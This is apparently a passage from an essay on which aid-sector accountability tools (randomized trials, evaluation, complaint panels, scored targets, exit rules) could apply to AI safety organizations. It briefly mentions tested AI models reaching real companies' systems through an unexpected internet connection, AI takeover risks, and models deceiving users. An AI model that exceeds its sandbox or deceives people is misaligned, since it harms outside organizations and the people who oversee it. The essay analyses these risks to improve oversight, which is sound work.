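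He also offered a rough calculation. If all the aid given since the end of colonial rule, almost $1 trillion, had achieved nothing except to raise African life expectancy by one year, it would still have added at least a billion years of life, for about $1,000 each. The same gain from medicine in rich countries would cost at least $50 trillion. The calculation assumes a benefit instead of measuring one. As a reader objected, it also leaves out the conditions that donors attached to aid, such as cuts in health spending, which may have shortened lives. But it shows how a small benefit for very many people can outweigh a lot of harm.

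Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, agreed with Wenar that charity evaluators should disclose harms and include them in their estimates, but he did not think that harm or uncertainty gave people a reason to stop donating. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, quotes Pettigrew's warning that helping only people nearby would "abandon some of the people suffering most". Schliesser adds that aid reliably benefits people with careers in aid, and that better institutions and freer trade might do more for the poor than donations.

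GiveWell answered that its research does consider side effects, and that most of Wenar's information was already on its website. It had left fishing out of its model because it believed the problem was small. Surveys of its largest net programme generally found that 60 to 80 percent of the nets were in use. Even if the robberies caused one death for every $100,000 donated, the cost of saving a life through that charity would rise by less than 5 percent, from about $4,560 to $4,780.

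Critics who think GiveWell relies too much on spreadsheets have a better case, and GiveWell partly agrees. An internal review found that it had not talked enough with outside experts. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* reports that its staff spent 240 days at conferences and on site visits in 2024, up from 60 the year before. GiveWell thinks this helped it avoid making about $4 million in grants.

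Wenar's own proposals need the same scrutiny. In his book *Blood Oil* he favours tariffs and bans on goods from dictatorships that depend on natural resources. A commenter on Schliesser's essay accused him of ignoring extensive research on how economic sanctions can hurt the poor. The conflict minerals law probably caused infant deaths, even though it stopped short of a ban.

In the discussion under Wenar's later *Open Letter to Young EAs*, a critic complained that he asked donors to picture the people their aid might hurt but not the people who would die without it. Another commenter pointed out that if somebody saves a choking person with the Heimlich manoeuvre, the rescuer, the instructor and the inventor can each truthfully claim to have saved that life. AI safety donors could easily be misled by such claims. If an AI law passed only because three groups each did essential work, each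 group can claim the whole law, and a donor who adds up their reports will count three laws.

### The odds of doing more good than harm

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) is AI safety's version of Wenar's list. The dangers Schmied takes seriously include speeding up AI, falsely reassuring people and turning the public against the cause. Regulation could make war between great powers more likely. Concentrating power over AI could help a dictator, and spreading it could help criminals. Work that prevents an AI takeover could make a human one more likely, which might be worse. Controlling AI systems could make them hostile, or harm them if they have interests of their own.

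In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, a reader added that security software has often given attackers a new way in, because it has privileged access to the systems it protects. Tools that monitor and control AI could create the same weakness.

The list names harms that a group's annual report would probably omit, which is what Wenar wanted GiveWell to do. By Quiggin's standard it is incomplete, because it doesn't estimate how large the harms are or weigh them against benefits. Many possible harms could still add up to less than one large benefit. Schmied himself puts the chance that AI safety has done more good than harm so far at "maybe 60%", and adds that new arguments could easily change his mind.

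Karnofsky is even less confident about his own work. Schmied quotes him putting the odds that it does good at "worse than 51/49", meaning barely better than even. His example is an alignment method that draws researchers away from a better one, or makes people think the problem is solved when it isn't. He still thinks AI safety is a great cause and continues to work on it.

This can be consistent, because the chance of doing good is different from the amount of good. A project with a 51 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 49 percent chance of causing 100 deaths would save a net 461 lives on average. A project with a 60 percent chance of saving 100 lives and a 40 percent chance of causing 1,000 deaths would cause a net 340 deaths on average. Schmied's 60 percent and Karnofsky's 51 percent therefore aren't enough to determine whether the work is worth doing.

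Quiggin could compare the benefits and harms of bed nets because researchers have measured their effects. *Quotes* expresses doubt that anybody can weigh the effects of AI safety work precisely enough to call it good or bad on balance without making an arbitrary choice. This is probably right for the field as a whole, but it is also true of doing nothing, since nobody knows what would happen if safety groups shut down. Narrower decisions are easier to assess. For example, a testing team can weigh what it learns by giving a model internet access against the damage the model might do, and it can reconsider after an incident.

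### Industrial disasters as an alternative

Nuclear accidents and plane crashes may be a better comparison than aid for AI developers, since developers are also businesses with products, deadlines and competitors. Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons from such disasters that they think organizations have failed to learn:

1. Organizations underestimate risks, often because different people each know only part of the problem.
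2. They reward growth and speed more than safety.
3. They work in a permanent rush and save time by cutting precautions.
4. They discourage bad news.
5. They assume that a system is safe if each of its parts works correctly.
6. They leave operators or users to take the blame.

In most of these disasters, as in the aid cases, somebody knew about the danger, often someone inside the organization. Engineers warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather in 1986, but managers under pressure at NASA and its contractor overrode them. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that rising interest rates could badly damage the bank, and then changed the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Anthropic also changed its rules before announcing that it had crossed a threshold under them, though it published the change and gave its reasons.

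The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test, which makes it an uncomfortable precedent for AI testing. Managers had delayed the test for hours so the plant could keep supplying power to factories, and the late shift did not recognize how dangerous the reactor's condition had become. Investigators found no single broken part. The AI models that broke into real organizations in 2026 were likewise doing roughly what their testers had asked, but the testers were wrong about what the models could reach.

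Kroll and colleagues' fifth lesson also applies to medical chatbots, which could pass every test and still be unsafe in an understaffed clinic. The researchers argue that making a nurse responsible for every error only shifts the blame.

Aid remains a better comparison than industrial safety for donors, campaigners and training programmes, because they don't build dangerous technology themselves and they spend one group's money to change what happens to another. Much of the progress in industrial safety also came from investigating repeated accidents, which nobody could do after a catastrophe that kills everyone. Kroll and colleagues chose disasters to study, so their cases, like the famous aid failures, cannot show how often these habits end badly.

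Kroll and colleagues would object to part of this comparison. They reject the idea of existential risk from AI because they think it distracts from the harm that real systems do now, especially to people who are already disadvantaged. But the habits they describe would be dangerous whether a company builds today's systems or far more powerful ones, because a safety team that cannot stop a faulty medical chatbot from reaching patients is unlikely to be able to stop the release of one of the more powerful models.

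## Which accountability mechanisms from aid can transfer

In most of the aid cases, people knew about the problems but could not make the planners act on them. Aid agencies, donors and their critics have spent decades building mechanisms to deal with this, from randomized trials to complaint panels. AI safety groups could adopt some of them almost unchanged, but others depend on conditions the field lacks.

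### Four conditions

Holding an organization to account takes four things:

1. A result that somebody can observe, such as whether a pump gives water.
2. A comparison with what would have happened anyway.
3. Standing to complain, meaning that somebody outside the organization has a right to an answer.
4. Power to act on the finding, for example by withdrawing money, stopping the project or ordering a remedy.

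Accountability requires a visible result, evidence of what caused it, and someone with the power to act on it. The trial of No Lean Season measured the program's result against a comparison group, and GiveWell could withdraw its recommendation. The cholera victims in Haiti could show the harm and trace its cause, but the UN refused to hear their claims and no court would force it to. Most mechanisms meet only one or two of these conditions, so they work best in combination.

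### Randomized trials

Trials give the most convincing comparisons in aid, and sometimes they change decisions, as the one in Bangladesh did. In AI safety, models are the easiest subjects for a trial. A researcher can train ten copies of a model, apply a safety method to five chosen at random, and count how often each copy deceives its users. Villages in an aid trial can't be matched this closely. But the experiment only tests whether the method works in the laboratory, not whether developers will adopt it.

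Trials with people are harder. If training programmes pooled enough applicants, they could admit some by lottery, or compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. A campaign could send different messages to randomly chosen households and survey them a few months later. Lobbying is poorly suited to trials. If a group briefed 50 randomly chosen US senators and left the other 50 alone, it could reliably detect only an effect of about 28 percentage points or more on their support for a bill. The senators would also talk to each other, which would make the comparison less reliable. Nobody can run a trial on whether the whole field prevents a catastrophe, because there is no second world to compare with ours.

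### Independent evaluation

Aid evaluators usually work from six criteria that the OECD's committee of donors maintains. They need little translation for AI safety:

| Criterion | Question for a group that tests AI models |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the tests cover the most serious dangers? |
| Coherence | Does the work fit with what other testers and regulators do? |
| Effectiveness | Do the tests find dangerous abilities that models really have? |
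| Efficiency | Could a cheaper test have found the same things? |
| Impact | Did anybody delay, change or withdraw a model because of a result, and did the testing do any harm? |
| Sustainability | Will the tests still work on models that can tell they are being tested? |

Relevance is easy to skip, because people who have already chosen a solution seldom want to reconsider it. 3ie, a nonprofit that promotes evaluation in development, cites a major effort in Egypt to provide childcare so that more women could take jobs. The planners assumed that the cost of childcare kept women at home, but the evidence pointed to social norms. An evaluator who only counted nursery places would have approved of the project.

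The impact criterion includes unintended harm, such as safety research that also advances AI capabilities. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) also warns that alignment research may make a system safe enough for a company to sell but not safe enough for society. The paper suggests that funders consult outside experts about a project and have people look for ways it could go wrong. Funders can do both before they pay, which is useful because people working on AI safety may not get the chance to learn from their worst mistake.

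Independent measurement matters even when an organization is honest. In 2022 GiveWell granted about $65 million to Evidence Action, the charity that had promptly closed No Lean Season, for dispensers that let households treat their water with chlorine. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* reports that a separate study in Kenya later suggested far fewer people used the chlorine than the charity's routine monitoring indicated. GiveWell and Evidence Action then commissioned independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi, and GiveWell concluded that only about a third as many people were using the dispensers as it had estimated. It did not renew the grant, though it still supports dispensers elsewhere. UNICEF's findings about the PlayPump had also circulated among funders but had much less effect. The chlorine surveys went to a funder that still had a decision to make and was willing to change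 its mind.

Illinois will make outside review compulsory from 2028 by requiring annual audits. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise, check whether the developer complied with the law and assess its internal controls. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, adds that the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The developer has 30 days to publish what Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* calls a "high-level summary".

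An audit of this kind is narrower than an evaluation. Auditors check whether a company followed the rules, including its own safety framework. An evaluator would also ask whether following them made anybody safer. A company that has weakened its framework could therefore pass easily. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be rehired next year even if this year's fee is guaranteed. A draft federal bill would address part of this problem by having the government license and oversee the organizations that do these audits (DLA Piper, 2026).

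### Testing a claim to have changed a law

Most policy work has no comparison group, so aid evaluators often assess it with contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed around 2000. Evaluators write down the claimed chain of causes and the other things that could have produced the same result. They collect evidence on each link, then gather more where the case is weakest. Finally, they judge whether the project probably contributed to the result, without estimating its percentage of the credit.

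Process tracing is a way to weigh the evidence. For each fact, the evaluator asks how likely it would be if the claim were true and how likely if a rival explanation were true. Suppose that an AI policy group claims its briefing put a clause into a law, and that an evaluator starts by giving this a 30 percent chance. With invented figures, single facts would change that chance as follows:

| What the evaluator finds | Likelihood if the briefing led to the clause | Likelihood if it did not | Chance that the claim is true |
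|---|---|---|---|
| The clause repeats an unusual phrase from the briefing | 40% | 4% | 81% |
| The clause has no such phrase | 60% | 96% | 21% |
| The drafters read the briefing before writing the clause | 95% | 50% | 45% |
| The drafters had not read it | 5% | 50% | 4% |

Evaluators call the repeated phrase a "smoking gun" because finding it is strong evidence for the claim, though not finding it proves little. Whether the drafters read the briefing is a "hoop" test. If they never read it, the claim is almost certainly false, but showing that they did is only weak support, since plenty of officials read briefings that change nothing. A group that reports only its meetings with officials gives donors this weaker kind of evidence.

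GiveWell had the same difficulty with $13 million in grants to Results for Development, which advised Tanzania's government on treating children with pneumonia. The share of clinics stocking the right antibiotic rose from about 48 to 90 percent, but the government had already been working towards this. GiveWell's staff found that stocks of other medicines had grown more slowly, which is evidence against a general improvement in supplies. The government might still have prioritized this antibiotic without any advice, so GiveWell is less confident about these grants than about others it has reviewed.

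The method suits AI policy well, because evaluators can study a law's drafts and amendments and question people who saw it made. Private lobbying is harder to trace, but evaluators can interview officials in confidence and publish only the conclusion. They should apply the same tests to claims of harm. Someone who thinks Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI sped up AI development should be able to name a decision that would have gone differently without it.

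### A panel for people who say a project harmed them

A complaint body lets people affected by a project start a complaint process themselves, whereas evaluators answer to whoever hires them. The World Bank created the first such body at any international organization in 1994, according to Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). Communities that believe a Bank project has harmed or will harm them can complain to a three-member Inspection Panel. If the Bank's board agrees to an investigation, the panel examines whether the Bank broke its own policies. Managers then write an action plan, but the panel cannot order compensation.

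Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve* explains that people can complain to the panel before the board approves a project, when the design is still easy to change, and up to fifteen months after the project closes. By May 2026 the panel had received 186 complaints, or about six a year.

Its record of remedying harm is poor. According to Devex's *World Bank finally approves Inspection Panel reforms after 2-year standoff*, the Bank's own evaluation group accused managers of failing to carry out their action plans properly. The board then let the panel check on the plans, but only in complex or risky cases and with the board's approval. In September 2021, the panel registered a complaint about a coastal project in Togo. The World Bank Group task force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) lists the action plan as still under way four and a half years later. Bank Information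 Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance* describes a "persistent inability to deliver remedy".

Even so, the Bank's critics do not want to lose the panel. On 8 June 2026 the Bank's boards approved merging it with two other complaint bodies, and the World Bank (2026) promises that the new body will be independent of management. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) reports that civil society groups still have doubts about this. Campaigners against the merger concede in Urgewald's *The demise of Accountability at the WBG* (2026) that the existing bodies "did not solve the Bank's problems", but they value having a place where people can get those problems named and documented, which the Haitian cholera victims never had.

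A similar panel could work for AI testing. It would need written rules to judge developers by, and developers already have written safety frameworks. People whose websites or computer systems a model might reach could object to a test plan beforehand or complain afterwards. Several testers could share one panel, which should report to their boards rather than to the teams that run the tests. The panel would also need a rule that testers must tell the people affected about any break-in, since they can't complain about one they don't know about.

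The law alone won't fill this gap. Under the Illinois act, only the attorney general can seek penalties, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the act gives nobody else a right to sue. A complaint panel would be much less useful for the largest objection to AI companies, that they are building dangerous technology at all, because everybody has standing to make that complaint and only a legislature can properly decide it.

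### Promises that relief agencies make to the people they help

After the Rwandan emergency, relief agencies began to write common standards for their own conduct. These efforts led in 2014 to the Core Humanitarian Standard, a set of nine commitments to people in a crisis. For example, people should be able to take part in decisions, complain safely and get an answer, and receive help that does them no harm. An agency can assess itself against the standard or pay independent auditors to do it. Agencies have repeatedly scored worst on the commitment about complaints.

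AI safety groups could borrow that commitment in particular. A testing organization might promise to contact anybody whose system its models reach, publish an address for complaints and answer them within a fixed time. Funders could make this promise a condition of a grant. The danger is that a group makes the promise without keeping it, for example by setting up a complaints page and never reading the complaints. An auditor can check for this by submitting one.

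Most of the other commitments fit AI safety less well. A relief agency can ask the people in a camp what they need, but AI safety groups can't ask everyone they want to protect, because that includes everyone alive.

### Two trials of community monitoring in Uganda

Giving people information and a meeting is easier than giving them power, and for a time it seemed to be enough. In a trial that began in 2004, the economists Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson randomly chose 25 of 50 Ugandan health centres. Local charities gave villagers report cards on their centre's performance, then brought villagers and staff together to agree on improvements. *Power to the People*, the economists' article on the trial, reported a third fewer deaths among children under five after a year and became one of the best-known studies of accountability in aid.

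Ten years later, a larger trial tested a programme modelled on the first one. The trial, reported in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026), followed 187 health centres and more than 7,000 households. Care improved slightly. For instance, treated centres were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important medicines, and patients were somewhat more satisfied. But people did not use the centres more, child deaths did not measurably fall, and villagers put no more pressure on staff than before.

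The first result may have been partly luck. *Bottom-up Accountability in Uganda* (Bailey and Mujune, 2021) points out that 25 treated centres were too few for a reliable test. Conditions had also changed by the second trial, when 59 of every 1,000 children across Uganda died before the age of five, down from 117 at the time of the first. In the part of the later sample where child deaths had been highest, the programme did seem to reduce them, so similar programmes might still help where health care is very bad.

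The most important part of the explanation is probably that villagers had no power to discipline or dismiss a nurse. Staff could also blame shortages on the government, often truthfully, and villagers had no way to tell who was at fault. Local health officials do have authority over staff, which may explain why care improved nearly twice as much where they came to the meetings. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not choose at random which meetings the officials attended.

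Much of AI governance also relies on the hope that publishing information will put pressure on companies. State laws require companies to publish safety frameworks, and nonprofits publish comparisons of them. Ordinary readers of these documents are in roughly the same position as the villagers with their report cards, because they have no way to act on what they learn. Publication is more likely to work when it reaches people with leverage over the company, such as regulators, large customers or the engineers it wants to hire.

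### The cost of tight control

More control from above does not always help either. Honig (2019), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, collected ratings of more than 9,000 aid projects by nine agencies. Some of these agencies answer to suspicious legislatures or boards, so their managers set many targets and give field staff little freedom. Honig compared how well each agency's projects did in unstable and stable countries.

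All the agencies did worse in unstable countries, but performance fell far more for the tightly controlled ones. On a roughly six-point scale, the most tightly controlled agency's projects would score over half a point lower in a country like Nigeria than in one like Armenia. For the least tightly controlled agency, the difference would be about 0.06 points.

Because the agencies rated their own projects, Honig compared each agency only with itself, not with the others. This removes the effect of generous ratings as long as each agency is equally generous everywhere. But with only nine agencies, some difference between them other than control could explain part of the pattern.

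Two projects in South Africa show how control can do damage. In the mid-2000s, the American aid agency, USAID, and its British counterpart, DFID, both tried to help local governments manage their money. USAID had to show Congress results, so its contractors held training sessions and counted who came. DFID placed advisers in municipalities for long periods and let them set their own goals. USAID later placed some advisers too, by some accounts because South African officials had seen which approach worked better. One person who had worked for several contractors told Honig that USAID's demands led people to "document more than do".

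AI policy is at least as unpredictable as municipal finance. A new government or a new model can make a year's plan pointless, but an organization funded to hold 50 meetings will still hold them. Yet Honig calls relying on field staff's judgement a "second-best strategy", for use when control from above would do more damage, in a passage quoted in Oxfam's *Book Review*. Some safety work needs strict rules. For example, a checklist should cover whether a test environment has a working internet connection, because testers who relied on an assumption about it let models into real companies' systems.

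### Targets with probabilities

To fix such reports, the adviser to wealthy donors who described the 20 policy recommendations proposes that donor and grantee agree in writing on a handful of targets before the donor gives any money. The grantee also estimates the probability of meeting each target at that point. Once a year, they score all the targets, including the ones the grantee missed. The targets should be outcomes, such as a bill passing, rather than activities, such as meetings.

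The probabilities can reveal two kinds of exaggeration. A fundraiser may describe an impressive goal that the staff responsible for it give only a 10 percent chance, and a group that offers nothing below 95 percent may be choosing targets it can't miss. The adviser thinks all this should take a grantee about half a day. Someone who has worked inside such an organization replied that it takes longer even for one funder, and much longer when several funders each want their own indicators. The adviser agrees that funders should share one set of indicators.

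He gives the example of a climate group whose targets included protecting an energy loan programme (25 percent), keeping tax credits for geothermal and nuclear power (60 percent) and getting a bill on industrial emissions through the House of Representatives (20 percent). Suppose, purely for illustration, that the group kept the tax credits and failed at the other two. A common measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0:

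[(0.25 − 0)² + (0.60 − 1)² + (0.20 − 0)²] ÷ 3 = (0.0625 + 0.16 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.0875

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The formula also encourages honesty. A group that believes a target has a 25 percent chance of being met can expect a score of about 0.19 if it writes 25 percent and 0.25 if it writes 50 percent.

The score measures calibration, meaning how well the probabilities matched events, and not whether the group achieved anything worthwhile. Other invented outcomes make this clear:

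| Forecasts | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 60%, 20% | Only the 60% target succeeded | 0.0875 |
| 25%, 60%, 20% | All three failed | 0.154 |
| 25%, 60%, 20% | Only the 20% target succeeded | 0.354 |
| 95% for each of three newsletters | The group sent all three | 0.0025 |

The group that sent its newsletters has by far the best score, though it has done nothing of value. In the third row, the group has won a vote in the House and gets the worst score. A group that fails at everything scores better than it should have expected, because even honest forecasts of 25, 60 and 20 percent give an average score of about 0.20.

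A donor should therefore judge first whether the targets are worth reaching, and use the score only to decide how far to trust the group's next forecasts. Three targets are too few even for that. If the targets are independent, all three will fail about one time in four even when the forecasts are exactly right. Scores over several years would be better evidence.

Written targets can also cause the problem Honig found, if they lead a group to keep pursuing a bill after it has become hopeless. A sensible agreement would let the grantee replace a target during the year, as long as the old target, the date of the change and the reason stay on record.

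### Reviews, admissions of failure and exit rules

Funders make forecasts too, and GiveWell has begun to check its own. Its *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, published in July 2025, reviewed two grants in Nigeria. GiveWell had expected that a $17 million grant for vaccination incentives would prevent 4,300 deaths, and now estimates 7,900, mainly because the cost per child fell by half. It had expected a vitamin A programme to prevent 2,200 deaths, and now estimates 450. New data suggested that fewer children than expected lacked the vitamin, and that more would have received it without the programme.

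These are revised estimates, not counts of children saved, and GiveWell remains very unsure about the vitamin figure, but anyone can see what it believed before and after. Twelve days after publication, it found an error that had roughly halved the vaccination programme's estimated effectiveness, and it published the correction with an explanation. AI safety funders could do the same for the intermediate steps in their plans. They could record how many graduates they expect a programme to place, or which company they expect to adopt a method, and compare these predictions with what happened.

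Some aid organizations routinely publish their failures. Engineers Without Borders Canada began doing so with a report covering 2008. Such reports cost little to produce and can save others from repeating a mistake, but the organization chooses which failures to admit and will probably pick those it has already fixed. A list of every target it set in advance would leave less room for this selection. In AI safety, authors would also have to leave out details that could help somebody misuse a model, and a frank account of harm may help someone who sues the organization.

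Finding a failure is useful only if somebody acts on it. 3ie argues that producing evidence and using it are separate abilities, and that the aid sector has invested mostly in the first. An exit rule connects the two by committing an organization in advance to stop if a certain result appears. Evidence Action's promise to close programmes that did not work was a loose exit rule. A usable rule specifies the result, the person who decides and the date. The aid agencies in Goma left these out.

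The rule should also cover what happens afterwards. The vitamin A programme pulled out of two Nigerian states soon after starting there, because GiveWell's new estimates for them were below its threshold. GiveWell now thinks the quick exit may have strained relations with the state governments and contributed to a fall in the number of children reached.

Exit rules would suit single grants, research projects and training programmes. They are weaker for a frontier developer's promise to pause, because the developer would lose customers by pausing and can rewrite the rule. An outsider would need the power to enforce the original rule.

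### Saying in advance what would change your mind

Some of the most important decisions in AI safety, such as joining OpenAI or founding Anthropic, are not projects with yearly targets. Ngo proposes in *What just happened?* that leaders publicly state which beliefs such a decision depends on, admit it if events disprove one of those beliefs, and announce it if their reasons change.

Ngo's example is Dario Amodei, who he believes originally intended Anthropic not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. If Amodei had said this publicly, staff and the wider field would have found it easier to respond when the company began advancing it. Ngo wants individuals to make these statements in their own names, because no particular person has to answer for a group's statement.

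This would give outsiders something to check, and it takes almost no money or effort. It would have helped in the argument about RLHF, where people defended their work by pointing to one possible bottleneck in AI progress after another. A leader could still choose a belief too vague for events to disprove, but attaching a date and a probability would help, as it does with a grantee's targets. Nobody could enforce the promise, but employees and donors could decide whether to stay with a leader who broke it.

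A commenter called Jan, from the alignment group that had trouble raising money after holding back its ideas, objects that the people who act best get almost no credit. He says the field admires Daniel Kokotajlo for leaving OpenAI and warning the public, but an equally principled person who had never joined would have struggled to get noticed. In his view, most people can't keep making sacrifices that nobody rewards, and they tend to adopt beliefs that make the rewarded choice look right.

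Another commenter replied that a few million dollars isn't worth a greater chance of dying. Ngo answered that he is mainly trying to influence a few leaders, whose example would make restraint easier for others. Neither reply solves the problem of how a small group would pay its staff.

Funders could turn some restraint into a result they can observe. A group that decides not to pursue a dangerous idea could leave a dated, sealed description of it with someone trustworthy. If another researcher later published the idea, the funder could open the description and see that the group had held back. This would not work for ideas that stay secret, and some groups might file vague descriptions in the hope of a match.

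### How far each mechanism transfers

| Mechanism | Transfers well | Transfers in part | Does not transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | Safety methods, tested on copies of a model | Training programmes and campaign messages | Laws, and the prevention of a catastrophe |
| Independent evaluation | Grants, training programmes and testing groups | Audits of companies against rules they wrote themselves | A measurement of the final effect on catastrophic risk |
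| Contribution analysis and process tracing | Claims to have changed a law or a company's decision | Private lobbying, if officials will talk | Exact shares of credit |
| Complaint bodies | People whose systems a test has reached or might reach | People whom a test harmed without their knowledge, if testers must tell them | Objections to building powerful AI at all |
| Core Humanitarian Standard | The duty to receive and answer complaints | Outside certification, if auditors check what happens in practice | Commitments that assume a known group of recipients |
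| Community monitoring | Nothing so far | Published information that reaches a regulator, customer or employee with power | Information for people who can't act on it |
| Scored targets | Policy and research grants with dated outcomes | Comparisons between groups, after many forecasts | Judgements of whether a target was worth reaching |
| Failure reports and reviews of past grants | Mistaken forecasts and ordinary errors | Failures with details that could help people misuse a model | Learning from a catastrophe that nobody survives |
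| Exit rules | Single grants, projects and programmes | A company's promise to pause, if an outsider can enforce it | Decisions that nobody can reverse |
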